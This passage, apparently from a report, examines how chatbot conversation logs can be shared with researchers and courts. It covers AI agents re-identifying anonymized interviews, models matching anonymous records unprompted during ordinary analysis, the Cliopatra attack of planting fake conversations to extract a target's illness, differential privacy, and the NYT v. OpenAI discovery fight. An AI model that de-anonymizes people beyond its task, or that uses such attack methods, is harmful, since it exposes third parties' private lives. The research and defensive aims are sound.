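FINRA makes universities wait 36 months for trade data because a dealer's old positions are of little use to a rival. In 2029, somebody who identifies the dealer behind the bakery bond sale will learn about bonds that the dealer has probably already sold. But the baker could still lose a job in 2029 if the drinking were revealed, and Dana's illness could still matter to an employer.

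Old financial data can still be revealing, since the EDGAR logs showed that funds keep the same habits for years. Some chats, on the other hand, do become harmless with time, such as one about next week's product launch, which is harmless a month later. But FINRA can choose one delay for a whole market, while an AI company would have to sort its chats by subject to know which ones a delay would protect.

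Old text can also become easier to trace to its writer. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for research, replacing each name with a number. Within days The New York Times had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes the newspaper's report that she had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold. AOL withdrew the file, but copies are still online.

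Almost twenty years later, Ko and colleagues gave the same logs to an AI agent with web search. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, and chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. The share would have been much lower in a random sample. Still, those ten could be identified despite the age of their searches, and anyone who knows their names can now read what they once asked about illness, debt or divorce.

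### Whose secret it is

Most of the parties that FINRA's academic file could expose are firms, and unlike the baker, they had trade groups to argue for longer delays and stricter contracts. Ordinary people appear in some financial records, such as card purchases and the Consolidated Audit Trail, but only because they bought or sold something. Dana could appear in a chatbot log just by employing somebody who uses one.

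People have exposed others in this way for as long as such logs have existed. Thelma Arnold often searched for her friends' medical problems. The WildChat conversations in Mireshghallah and colleagues' study included a professor's recommendation letter, with the student's marks, and a business email that named the other party in a negotiation. The users had agreed to publication, but they could not consent for the student or the other party.

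Most people seem to recognise that chatbot conversations are sensitive, as 82% of respondents said in the survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025).

### Several attempts on the same interviews

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, conducted by an AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. They had agreed to publication, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviews resemble usage logs in that each is a free-text exchange between one person and one AI, with the names taken out.

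Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists mentioned published work. An AI agent searched the web for the publications, and Li checked its most confident answers by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Finding a paper only narrows the search to its authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

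Li rejected a seventh answer because the project did not seem to have been published yet. Once the paper comes out, the interview may become identifiable, much as a pension fund's annual report can reveal which trades were its own in data that an exchange released months earlier.

Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then made the terms of consent clearer in the dataset's description. But the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many would take as a promise of anonymity.

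In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists from interviews in which they had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of them and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because details in the interviews contradicted them. They stress that they cannot be sure of the true rate of correct identifications, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

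Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews. Because an agent may name different people on different runs, they generally accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
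| Wen and Li | All 1,250 participants | 43 | 3.4% |

The first two shares are high because the researchers chose the interviews most likely to lead somewhere. As shares of all 125 scientists, they are about 5% and 7%. The third is closer to the risk for a typical participant, but an agent can repeat the same mistake in three runs out of four.

### A test with known answers

Wen and Li therefore built a set of interviews whose subjects they knew. They started with 822 people who had answered questions on a Reddit forum under their own identities and linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, an AI model turned facts from those pages into an imaginary interview about AI at work, without names or other direct identifiers. Thirty volunteers tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and did no better than chance.

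The researchers then tested 15 set-ups, which combined AI models with different amounts of reasoning and, in most cases, web search. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. When the researchers counted only confident answers, professors were the easiest to identify, at an average of 51% across the set-ups, and actors were the hardest, at 6%.

An attacker could also tell which answers to trust, because the answers that the six strongest set-ups rated as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time. Anyone guessing the underwriters in FINRA's bond file had no similar way to tell which guesses to trust.

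Three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. A secure research environment without an internet connection would not prevent this if researchers used such a model inside it. The risk is greatest for people with a public profile, so it is higher for a professor than for the baker.

### What redaction removes

Removing names is the usual way to prepare chats for release, and courts have relied on it when ordering companies to hand chats over. Wen and Li tested it on 143 of their interviews in which at least one of 12 set-ups had already identified the person. They masked names and similar details with Presidio, the tool that WildChat's makers had used. At least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The true figure may be higher, because the paper reports the same 85.3% for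 a single model, Kimi K3, and the other set-ups probably identified a few people that Kimi missed.

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. It looks for names, but most of the identifying information was ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years. In the baker's message, it could remove "Dana" but would probably leave the mention of the flood.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried stronger anonymization methods on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews. The number is higher than the 43 above because it includes interviews that pointed to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. In their own method, an AI model finds the details that could identify the interviewee and rewrites only those passages. They then had three AI agents try to identify the interviewees from each version. To measure how much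 a researcher could still learn, they checked 4,758 pairings of a fact about an interviewee with something that person had said.

| Treatment | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Research detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard name masking | 26 to 40, depending on the agent | 95.6% |
| Targeted rewriting by AI | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Replacing words at random, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

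Targeted rewriting works far better than masking, but it loses about a quarter of the detail. When FINRA replaced a dealer's name with a code, every price and size stayed exact. In a chat, the identifying details are often the ones a researcher needs. A rewritten version of the baker's message might say that somebody in the food trade drinks before work and has a sick manager. That would be enough for a study of how chatbots answer questions about alcohol, but not for a study of night work.

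Misuse researchers would have a similar problem with a user who asks for forty letters, each from a different bank. If a program replaces every bank's name with "a bank", the letters look like forty drafts of one letter. Replacing the names with Bank 1, Bank 2 and so on would preserve the pattern, as a masked identifier does for a trader.

### How far the results apply to ordinary chats

The interviews contain more identifying detail than many chats. The AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, and in Wen and Li's tests the agents often searched for details from the first answer. Wen and Li's imaginary subjects each gave about 800 words of answers, while the median user in the part of WildChat that Pham and colleagues used typed 45 words per conversation.

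The people in the tests were also unusually easy to find. All 822 of Wen and Li's subjects had public web pages, and the researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate for the population. The same caution applies to Lermen and colleagues' test on users of the technology forum Hacker News. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, their agent identified 226 of 338 users, but all 338 had linked their forum profiles to LinkedIn, so they were not trying to hide who they were.

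Re-identification was much less successful in the test closest to ordinary use. Ko and colleagues picked 30 revealing conversations out of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and masked the names, email addresses and file paths. From these, their agent named one person. They could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group and had at most 12 possible users.

But a company's usage log may hold hundreds of conversations from one person, and most of these tests gave the agent a single interview. The agents also had only public web information, so they would probably find nothing about a baker with no web page, even though a colleague could recognise the baker from one message.

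### Identification without trying

FINRA's contract forbids universities to try to identify a dealer. A professor can keep that promise by not trying, but keeping it is harder for anyone who uses an AI agent to analyse the data. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in common. They asked for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 matched that person's records in 77% of cases, the smaller OpenAI model o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%.

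An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7%, 5% and zero, though the models also completed slightly fewer of the ordinary tasks. Wen and Li found such instructions less reliable when models could search the web and were told to identify the person. Across their 12 set-ups, a privacy instruction lowered the average success rate on the 143 interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the right name had appeared in its search results. To enforce a ban on re-identification, a data owner would therefore have to check what an agent searched for and found as well as what it reported.

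## Can researchers study conversations without reading them?

An AI company that never gives researchers the text of conversations does not have to monitor what their agents search for. With Anthropic Insights, Claude reads the conversations on Anthropic's servers, and researchers receive only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations. This is stricter than the Bundesbank's research centre, where visitors work on the records themselves. In spring 2026, three outside research teams used Anthropic Insights to study about 750,000 conversations without being able to read any of them.

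### From a message to a total

A researcher begins by writing questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Some have fixed answers, such as whether a user's frustration is low, medium or high. Others are open, such as what the user wants help with. Suppose a study asks that open question, and its random sample happens to include the baker who drinks before shifts. The tool then goes through five steps, according to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, the paper that introduced it, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026):

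1. Claude answers the question for each conversation. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details, so its answer for the baker might be "The user wants help to stop drinking before work."
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers into one group. The baker's answer might join those of 400 other people who want to drink less.
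3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the group's answers, with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a name and description, such as "Seeking help to cut down on alcohol".
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

If a question has fixed answers, the tool counts how often each one occurs. Researchers can also see how two sets of answers overlap, for example how many people who wanted to drink less were highly frustrated.

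In Anthropic's own tests, the tool reproduced the mix of topics in a set of invented conversations with 94% accuracy. An audit of its results from 5,000 conversations found no private data in any group.

### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic's partners in the pilot were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for expertise it lacked, and it already had relationships with all three, so the pilot is weak evidence of how it would treat a stranger or a hostile critic.

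| Partner | Data | Subject | Groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | How people work with AI | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

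The data came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. The Claude Code sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train its models on their data. Anthropic left out business and API customers.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's control was much narrower than the control CFTC managers had over their economists' papers, although a company can interpret "confidential information" broadly. Anthropic asked the partners to correct some of their descriptions of its method.

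Anthropic's staff also read every group description before sharing it. They say they shared most of those that described misuse and withheld only those that showed how users had got round the model's safeguards. The Stanford team's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the removals differently, as fewer than 5% of conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Anyone counting misuse in the released data would need to know which account is right. Anthropic did tell the partners which groups it had changed and why, and it has published the exact results they received, so outsiders can check the partners' arithmetic.

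### Trial runs and delays

Researchers who cannot read the conversations cannot easily tell whether Claude has misunderstood a question, so the partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text.

The Stanford team answered each question themselves for ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers initially matched theirs 56% of the time, so they rewrote the questions until the answers matched every time on the same conversations. This caught bad wording, but it does not show how often Claude would be right on conversations that weren't used for the rewriting. The team then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, which tested whether the answers varied, not whether they were correct.

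Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat, whose chats are more casual, but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. It withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted the results.

Anthropic's own researchers can reword a question many times over several weeks, but the partners could not because every new set of results needed another privacy review. The partnerships began in February, and the partners had about 60 days to analyse their results. Anthropic published early findings in August, when Oxford and METR were still writing theirs up. Anthropic said the pilot was slow by its own standards and took a lot of staff time, but did not say how much it cost. It has not yet decided how far to expand the programme.

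### What the partners found

The Stanford team found that people bring serious work to Claude. It rated tasks by whether mistakes would be hard to undo, affect other people or do much damage. Of the conversations it could rate, 44% were "consequential" and another 12% were "high stakes", a category that includes legal contracts and regulatory filings.

Anthropic summarised the 56% figure as over half of Claude conversations. But Stanford also reports that 34% of all conversations contained no task to rate. If the 56% excludes those conversations, the share of all conversations is about 37%.

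Users directed the work in 72% of conversations, and conversations about high-stakes tasks were almost twice as long as those about trivial ones. Nearly half of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. The team could not examine how any single misunderstanding unfolded because it had only aggregate data.

In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Totals cannot show which came first, since a cheerful user may also make Claude warmer. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Those results depend on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, though in an earlier study its estimates correlated with the times developers actually took.

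### Why harms look larger than they are

Anthropic gave its partners a list of ways to misread the results. The most serious comes from questions that assume a problem. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and does not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. In Anthropic's humorous example, when asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down.

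The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. The instructions for writing them slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, which helps staff notice real abuse but makes ordinary conversations sound alarming. Legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic strongly advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

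Even the size of a group is uncertain. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and the tool merges some groups that are too small to release alone. Each conversation goes into only one group per question, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The baker's message could count towards alcohol or a colleague's illness, but not both.

When Anthropic checked the original tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That check covered only topics, not the judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions that Oxford's study relies on.

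### The privacy audit

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify a user or otherwise expose private information. The specialists received $1,000 of Claude credits and were offered more.

They also received a threat model, a document that describes who might attack and what would count as success. It lists four harms:

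- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- exposing an organisation's private plans

The attacker in the document is an outsider who knows how the tool works, can use the best AI models, and can find anything an ordinary member of the public could.

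The Imperial team did not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. A company's private software could not have appeared as easily, because the pilot excluded business accounts. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and run the same test on future releases.

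The audit is good evidence about strangers who work from public information. It is weaker evidence about people with private knowledge, such as the baker's colleague, though even a colleague would learn little from a description that fits 400 people.

### The one left over

A minimum group size can fail to hide a small category if readers can find its count by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, a tool reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The tool hides the "high" category because too few people are in it, but readers can subtract 70 and 29 from 100 to find that exactly one conversation showed high frustration.

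The CFTC hides small counts of traders to prevent a similar calculation. In Anthropic's example, however, the reader learns that somebody was very frustrated but not who. Anthropic therefore treats the leak as harmful only if it leads to one of the four disclosures. That could happen if the question were more sensitive and the reader already knew a lot about the people in the group.

Combining "medium" and "high" into one category of 30% would close the gap, but the researcher would no longer know how many people were merely irritated. Larger groups also help, because the missing 1% of 10,000 conversations would be about 100.

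### Planted conversations

The Imperial team tried to learn secrets from existing results. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considers an attacker who adds fake conversations to the data before the tool analyses it. If these fill most of a group, the minimum group size no longer hides the one real person in it, and the fake conversations can also influence the group's published description.

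The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published design, rather than the live system. They ran the copy on WildChat conversations, to which they added invented medical chats. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and tried to learn the target's illness. When unsure, the attacker gave no answer.

| AI models in the copy | Conversations analysed | Symptoms known | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness |
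|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Alibaba's open models | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

Nearly every answer was correct. The often-quoted 65% comes from the weakest copy of the tool, and the real tool uses Claude and analyses far more conversations. Still, 2% is not negligible if a journalist or an abusive partner wants to find out about someone's illness.

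The automatic privacy check rejected none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and his colleagues had extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the highest mark for privacy, often because they contained no names. A disguised version of the attack, which produced harmless-looking descriptions, worked almost as well on the copy with Claude models. It might therefore get past human reviewers too, but the researchers did not test this.

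Anthropic considers it possible for outsiders to plant fake conversations in a study, but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The fakes would also have to be picked in the random sample, be sorted into the same group and pass human review.

Random sampling is a serious obstacle to an attacker who plants fake conversations. If people held 50 million conversations during the study period, a sample of 250,000 would include one in 200. The target's conversation would probably be left out, as would about 199 of every 200 fakes.

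Annamalai and colleagues replied that the pilot had made an attack easier, because partners know what a study will ask, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to suit it. They also pointed out that malicious users reportedly already send AI companies huge numbers of automated conversations, citing Anthropic's own report on misuse.

The reply is right that Anthropic's threat model has a gap. It considers an outsider who plants conversations and a dishonest researcher who writes a malicious question, but not a researcher who plants conversations. Such a researcher might also guess which dates the sample covers. METR's sample, for example, had to straddle the release of a new Claude model. The Imperial audit could not have tested this attack, because the specialists received results from samples that Anthropic had already drawn. But random sampling would hinder a dishonest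 researcher as much as anyone else, so the attack is still much harder on the real system than on the copy.

### What differential privacy promises

Each of Anthropic's safeguards works against some attackers and not others. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, whatever the attacker knows. Peter Kairouz of Google, who co-wrote Cliopatra, has also helped develop a system based on differential privacy, so he is not a neutral critic of Anthropic's approach.

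Let D be a set of conversations, and let D′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be the process that produces the published results, and let S be any set of results that it might publish. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit, and it is zero in the simplest systems.

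If the one highly frustrated user was the baker, the true count is 1 with the baker's conversation and 0 without it. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number to it. That number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving each time.

| Published count | Probability if the baker is in the data | Probability if not |
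|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If a reader thought there was a 1% chance that the baker was in the data, seeing a published count of 1 should raise that estimate to about 2%. The subtraction no longer works, because nobody can tell whether the remaining 1 is a person or noise.

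The noise changes the count by about 1.3 on average, which makes a count of 1 useless but hardly affects a count of 1,300.

This guarantee still applies if someone plants fake conversations, because the formula must hold for every possible D, including one full of fakes. But the protection weakens with each release. If the baker's conversation affects ten such counts, the probabilities can differ by a factor of 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024. The company must therefore set a total ε, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among all the results it wants to publish.

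### What Urania gains and loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, applies this idea to chatbot conversations. Urania also groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when forming the groups and counting their members. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description using only the most common keywords.

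The model that writes the descriptions never receives a conversation or a summary of one. For the baker's group, it might receive only "health", "alcohol" and "work". Anthropic Insights relies on Claude to leave out private details, but Urania's guarantee does not depend on a model doing so.

Protecting privacy this way loses detail. The researchers ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by an unprotected version of the tool it still found. It found 91% with no noise, 72% with a little noise, and 8% with the most noise they tried. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Small groups probably disappear first, and these would include rare kinds of misuse.

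Even those settings offer weak privacy guarantees. The separate budgets for grouping, counting and keywords add up to a total ε of about 17 for the version that found 72% of topics, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 24 million. For the version that found 8%, the total is 5 and the factor is about 150. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

Urania's descriptions were also vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the unprotected tool filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but it gave both versions very low scores, and Liu and colleagues suspected that human judges would notice the missing detail.

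Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Urania that added very little noise. At an ε of 25, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time when the copy ran on Claude models, compared with 100% for the copy of Anthropic's tool. At an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time on Claude models and every time on Qwen models. An ε of 25 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, so the 48% result suggests that even a little noise can hinder this attack.

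Newer privacy methods lose less information. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) had an AI answer factual questions about WildChat using only what each method released. It answered 6% to 7% of the questions correctly with Urania's output and 53% to 63% with SHIP's. SHIP sorts conversations into categories that suit the researcher's questions, then releases an artificial table with similar totals. The test favoured SHIP because SHIP's developers designed it for such questions and built the correct answers with the same three-level categories, whereas Urania is meant for exploring data without knowing what to ask. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation.

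### A large sample and a small epsilon

Google has since used Urania to study its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited pictures with Gemini. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by about 4% at most.

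The ε can be this small partly because the sample was random. If a study uses one conversation in 100, the other 99 cannot affect its results. Random sampling is also Anthropic's main defence against planted conversations, but differential privacy quantifies how much protection the sampling gives.

The study still produced 831 groups of conversations, with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". In nearly 80% of the social and viral conversations, users asked for pictures that included people. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons between categories on measures of how users worded their requests. The study shows that the method works on real traffic, but all of the researchers work at Google, so it doesn't show that outsiders can use it.

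The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has many. Somebody who made pictures in 100 conversations could have an effective ε of 4, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 55. Liu and colleagues describe protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. The simplest remedies are to add more noise or to use only a few conversations from each person, which would remove much of what a researcher needs to follow one user over time.

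## When can outsiders compel access to chat logs?

Anthropic and Google decided for themselves who could study their users' conversations, and how. But outsiders can sometimes obtain chat logs against a company's wishes. In a copyright case in New York, judges made OpenAI give opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Starting in January 2027, a European Union law on large online services may let researchers demand data about ChatGPT.

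### Why newspapers wanted the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and groups of authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs say OpenAI copied millions of articles and books to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the text to users. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying, for example when the result serves a new purpose.

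During discovery, the stage before trial in US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. A conversation in which ChatGPT recites an article could support the newspapers, while one about a recipe could support OpenAI's claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

The newspapers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. The sample covered consumer accounts from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers.

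### OpenAI's offer to search for them

In October 2025, the newspapers asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI offered to search it instead. Under the plan in its appeal (OpenAI, 2025), the two sides would agree on search terms, and software would look for strings of words that also appear in the newspapers' articles. OpenAI would hand over the matching conversations and supply only labels for the rest, such as whether somebody had used ChatGPT for news.

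The newspapers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their work, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The newspapers' lawyers would have read those and learned only the general character of the rest.

The plan was much like Anthropic Insights and shared its weakness, because the company would run the analysis. A newspaper that suspects OpenAI of hiding copies has little reason to trust OpenAI's search. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, notes that when one party controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. The newspapers also objected that agreeing on searches would reveal their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI answered that both sides had used the same methods elsewhere in the case for months.

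OpenAI's other objection was privacy. Its software would remove names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it would leave private information that doesn't identify anyone by itself, such as an illness, a trading strategy or a piece of source code. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the Times keep its own staff's chatbot logs private. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Times had invoked the legal protection for reporters' work, which most chats don't have.

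OpenAI's main precedent was a 2010 ruling in an insider-trading case. A federal appeals court ruled that a judge should not have ordered the defendants to give the SEC thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to the relevant ones.

### The three safeguards

In November 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. He found the wiretaps different because users had voluntarily sent their chats to OpenAI and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also found that no precedent required a court to choose the least burdensome method.

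Both judges relied on three safeguards. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit what the parties could do with the evidence.

The small sample lowers the chance that any one conversation is included, but it doesn't protect the people whose conversations are included. Removing identifying details helps less than the judges assumed, since AI agents can identify some people from redacted text. Privacy therefore depends heavily on the protective order, which works like FINRA's contract with universities, except that a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), only the newspapers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats.

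OpenAI overstated the risk when it warned the court, in a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, that anyone who sues an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations. Judge Wang found ordinary chats relevant partly because OpenAI's defence depends on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. A user who sued over one dangerous answer would have a weaker claim to other people's chats.

The newspapers also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which Anthropic produced five million pairs of prompts and answers. But OpenAI (2025) pointed out in another letter that Anthropic had offered them without filtering for relevance, so the judge never had to decide whether to compel their production.

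### Nineteen billion redactions

Much of what the public knows about the handover comes from the newspapers' July request for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The request gives one side's account, and long passages are blacked out.

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang put the sample at 15.4 million logs, an average of over 1,200 redactions per log. At a hearing in January, she called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*).

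A new version arrived on January 22, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The newspapers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made conversations about their articles harder to find.

The sample had also changed. OpenAI had deleted over a million of the chosen conversations before it could hand them over, and another 731,402 failed during processing, so it substituted others. The newspapers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, including their articles, to answer a question. They put the replaced share at 10%, but their figures come to roughly 9%.

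In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the chats it would otherwise delete, and the newspapers allege that OpenAI kept deleting them. OpenAI publicly fought the order because it covered chats that users had chosen to delete, and says it eventually restored users' control. Deleting a chat gives the user privacy but leaves an incomplete record for anyone who later studies the log.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it provided the chats under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. The newspapers had already complained about a similar arrangement for OpenAI's training data, which they had to inspect in a controlled environment that OpenAI set up in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI refused to install some of their software. In November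 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of the machines used for the inspection. OpenAI says the Times had requested the change that caused this and only needed to rerun its searches.

Whoever is to blame, the Bundesbank's visitors have an advantage over the newspapers because the central bank has little to lose from what visitors find. OpenAI, by contrast, ran the room where the newspapers looked for evidence against it.

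### Another 88 million

While the two sides argued over the 20 million conversations, OpenAI already held a larger set with identifying details removed. According to the newspapers, staff on an internal project had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023 and built tools to test for repeated text. OpenAI had told the court that it had no means of searching a large set of logs for specific content.

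On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce that set and another of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to block copied text, so they are a better place to look for copies. The judge also told the two sides to agree on a way to protect users' privacy (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). They were to discuss it at a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge the result.

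In May, OpenAI told the newspapers that the 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on the machine the newspapers used to inspect training data. The newspapers asked why OpenAI had then spent months resisting the conversations' release on privacy grounds. If OpenAI is right, the newspapers had access to the conversations for a year without recognising them, which shows that access is of little use without a description of the files.

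The newspapers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of others. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

### What the lawyers could do with them

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012% (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). The newspapers' earlier estimate was 200 to 1,200, but it covered anything related to their articles. The newspapers also say the deletions and redactions distorted the sample. In early November the judge had not yet ruled on OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against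 New York Times*).

The newspapers' lawyers and consultants received transcripts, while the researchers in Anthropic's pilot received only aggregates. Even in OpenAI's own 2025 study of ChatGPT use, the researchers could not read the million messages they analysed. A judge could overrule the company's objections to the lawyers' access, whereas researchers needed company permission.

Lawsuits are still a poor route for research. Only the parties can demand evidence, they must show that it is relevant to their claims or defences, and the protective order stops them from sharing it. A fraud researcher therefore cannot use the 20 million conversations to count fake bank letters.

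### ChatGPT as a search engine

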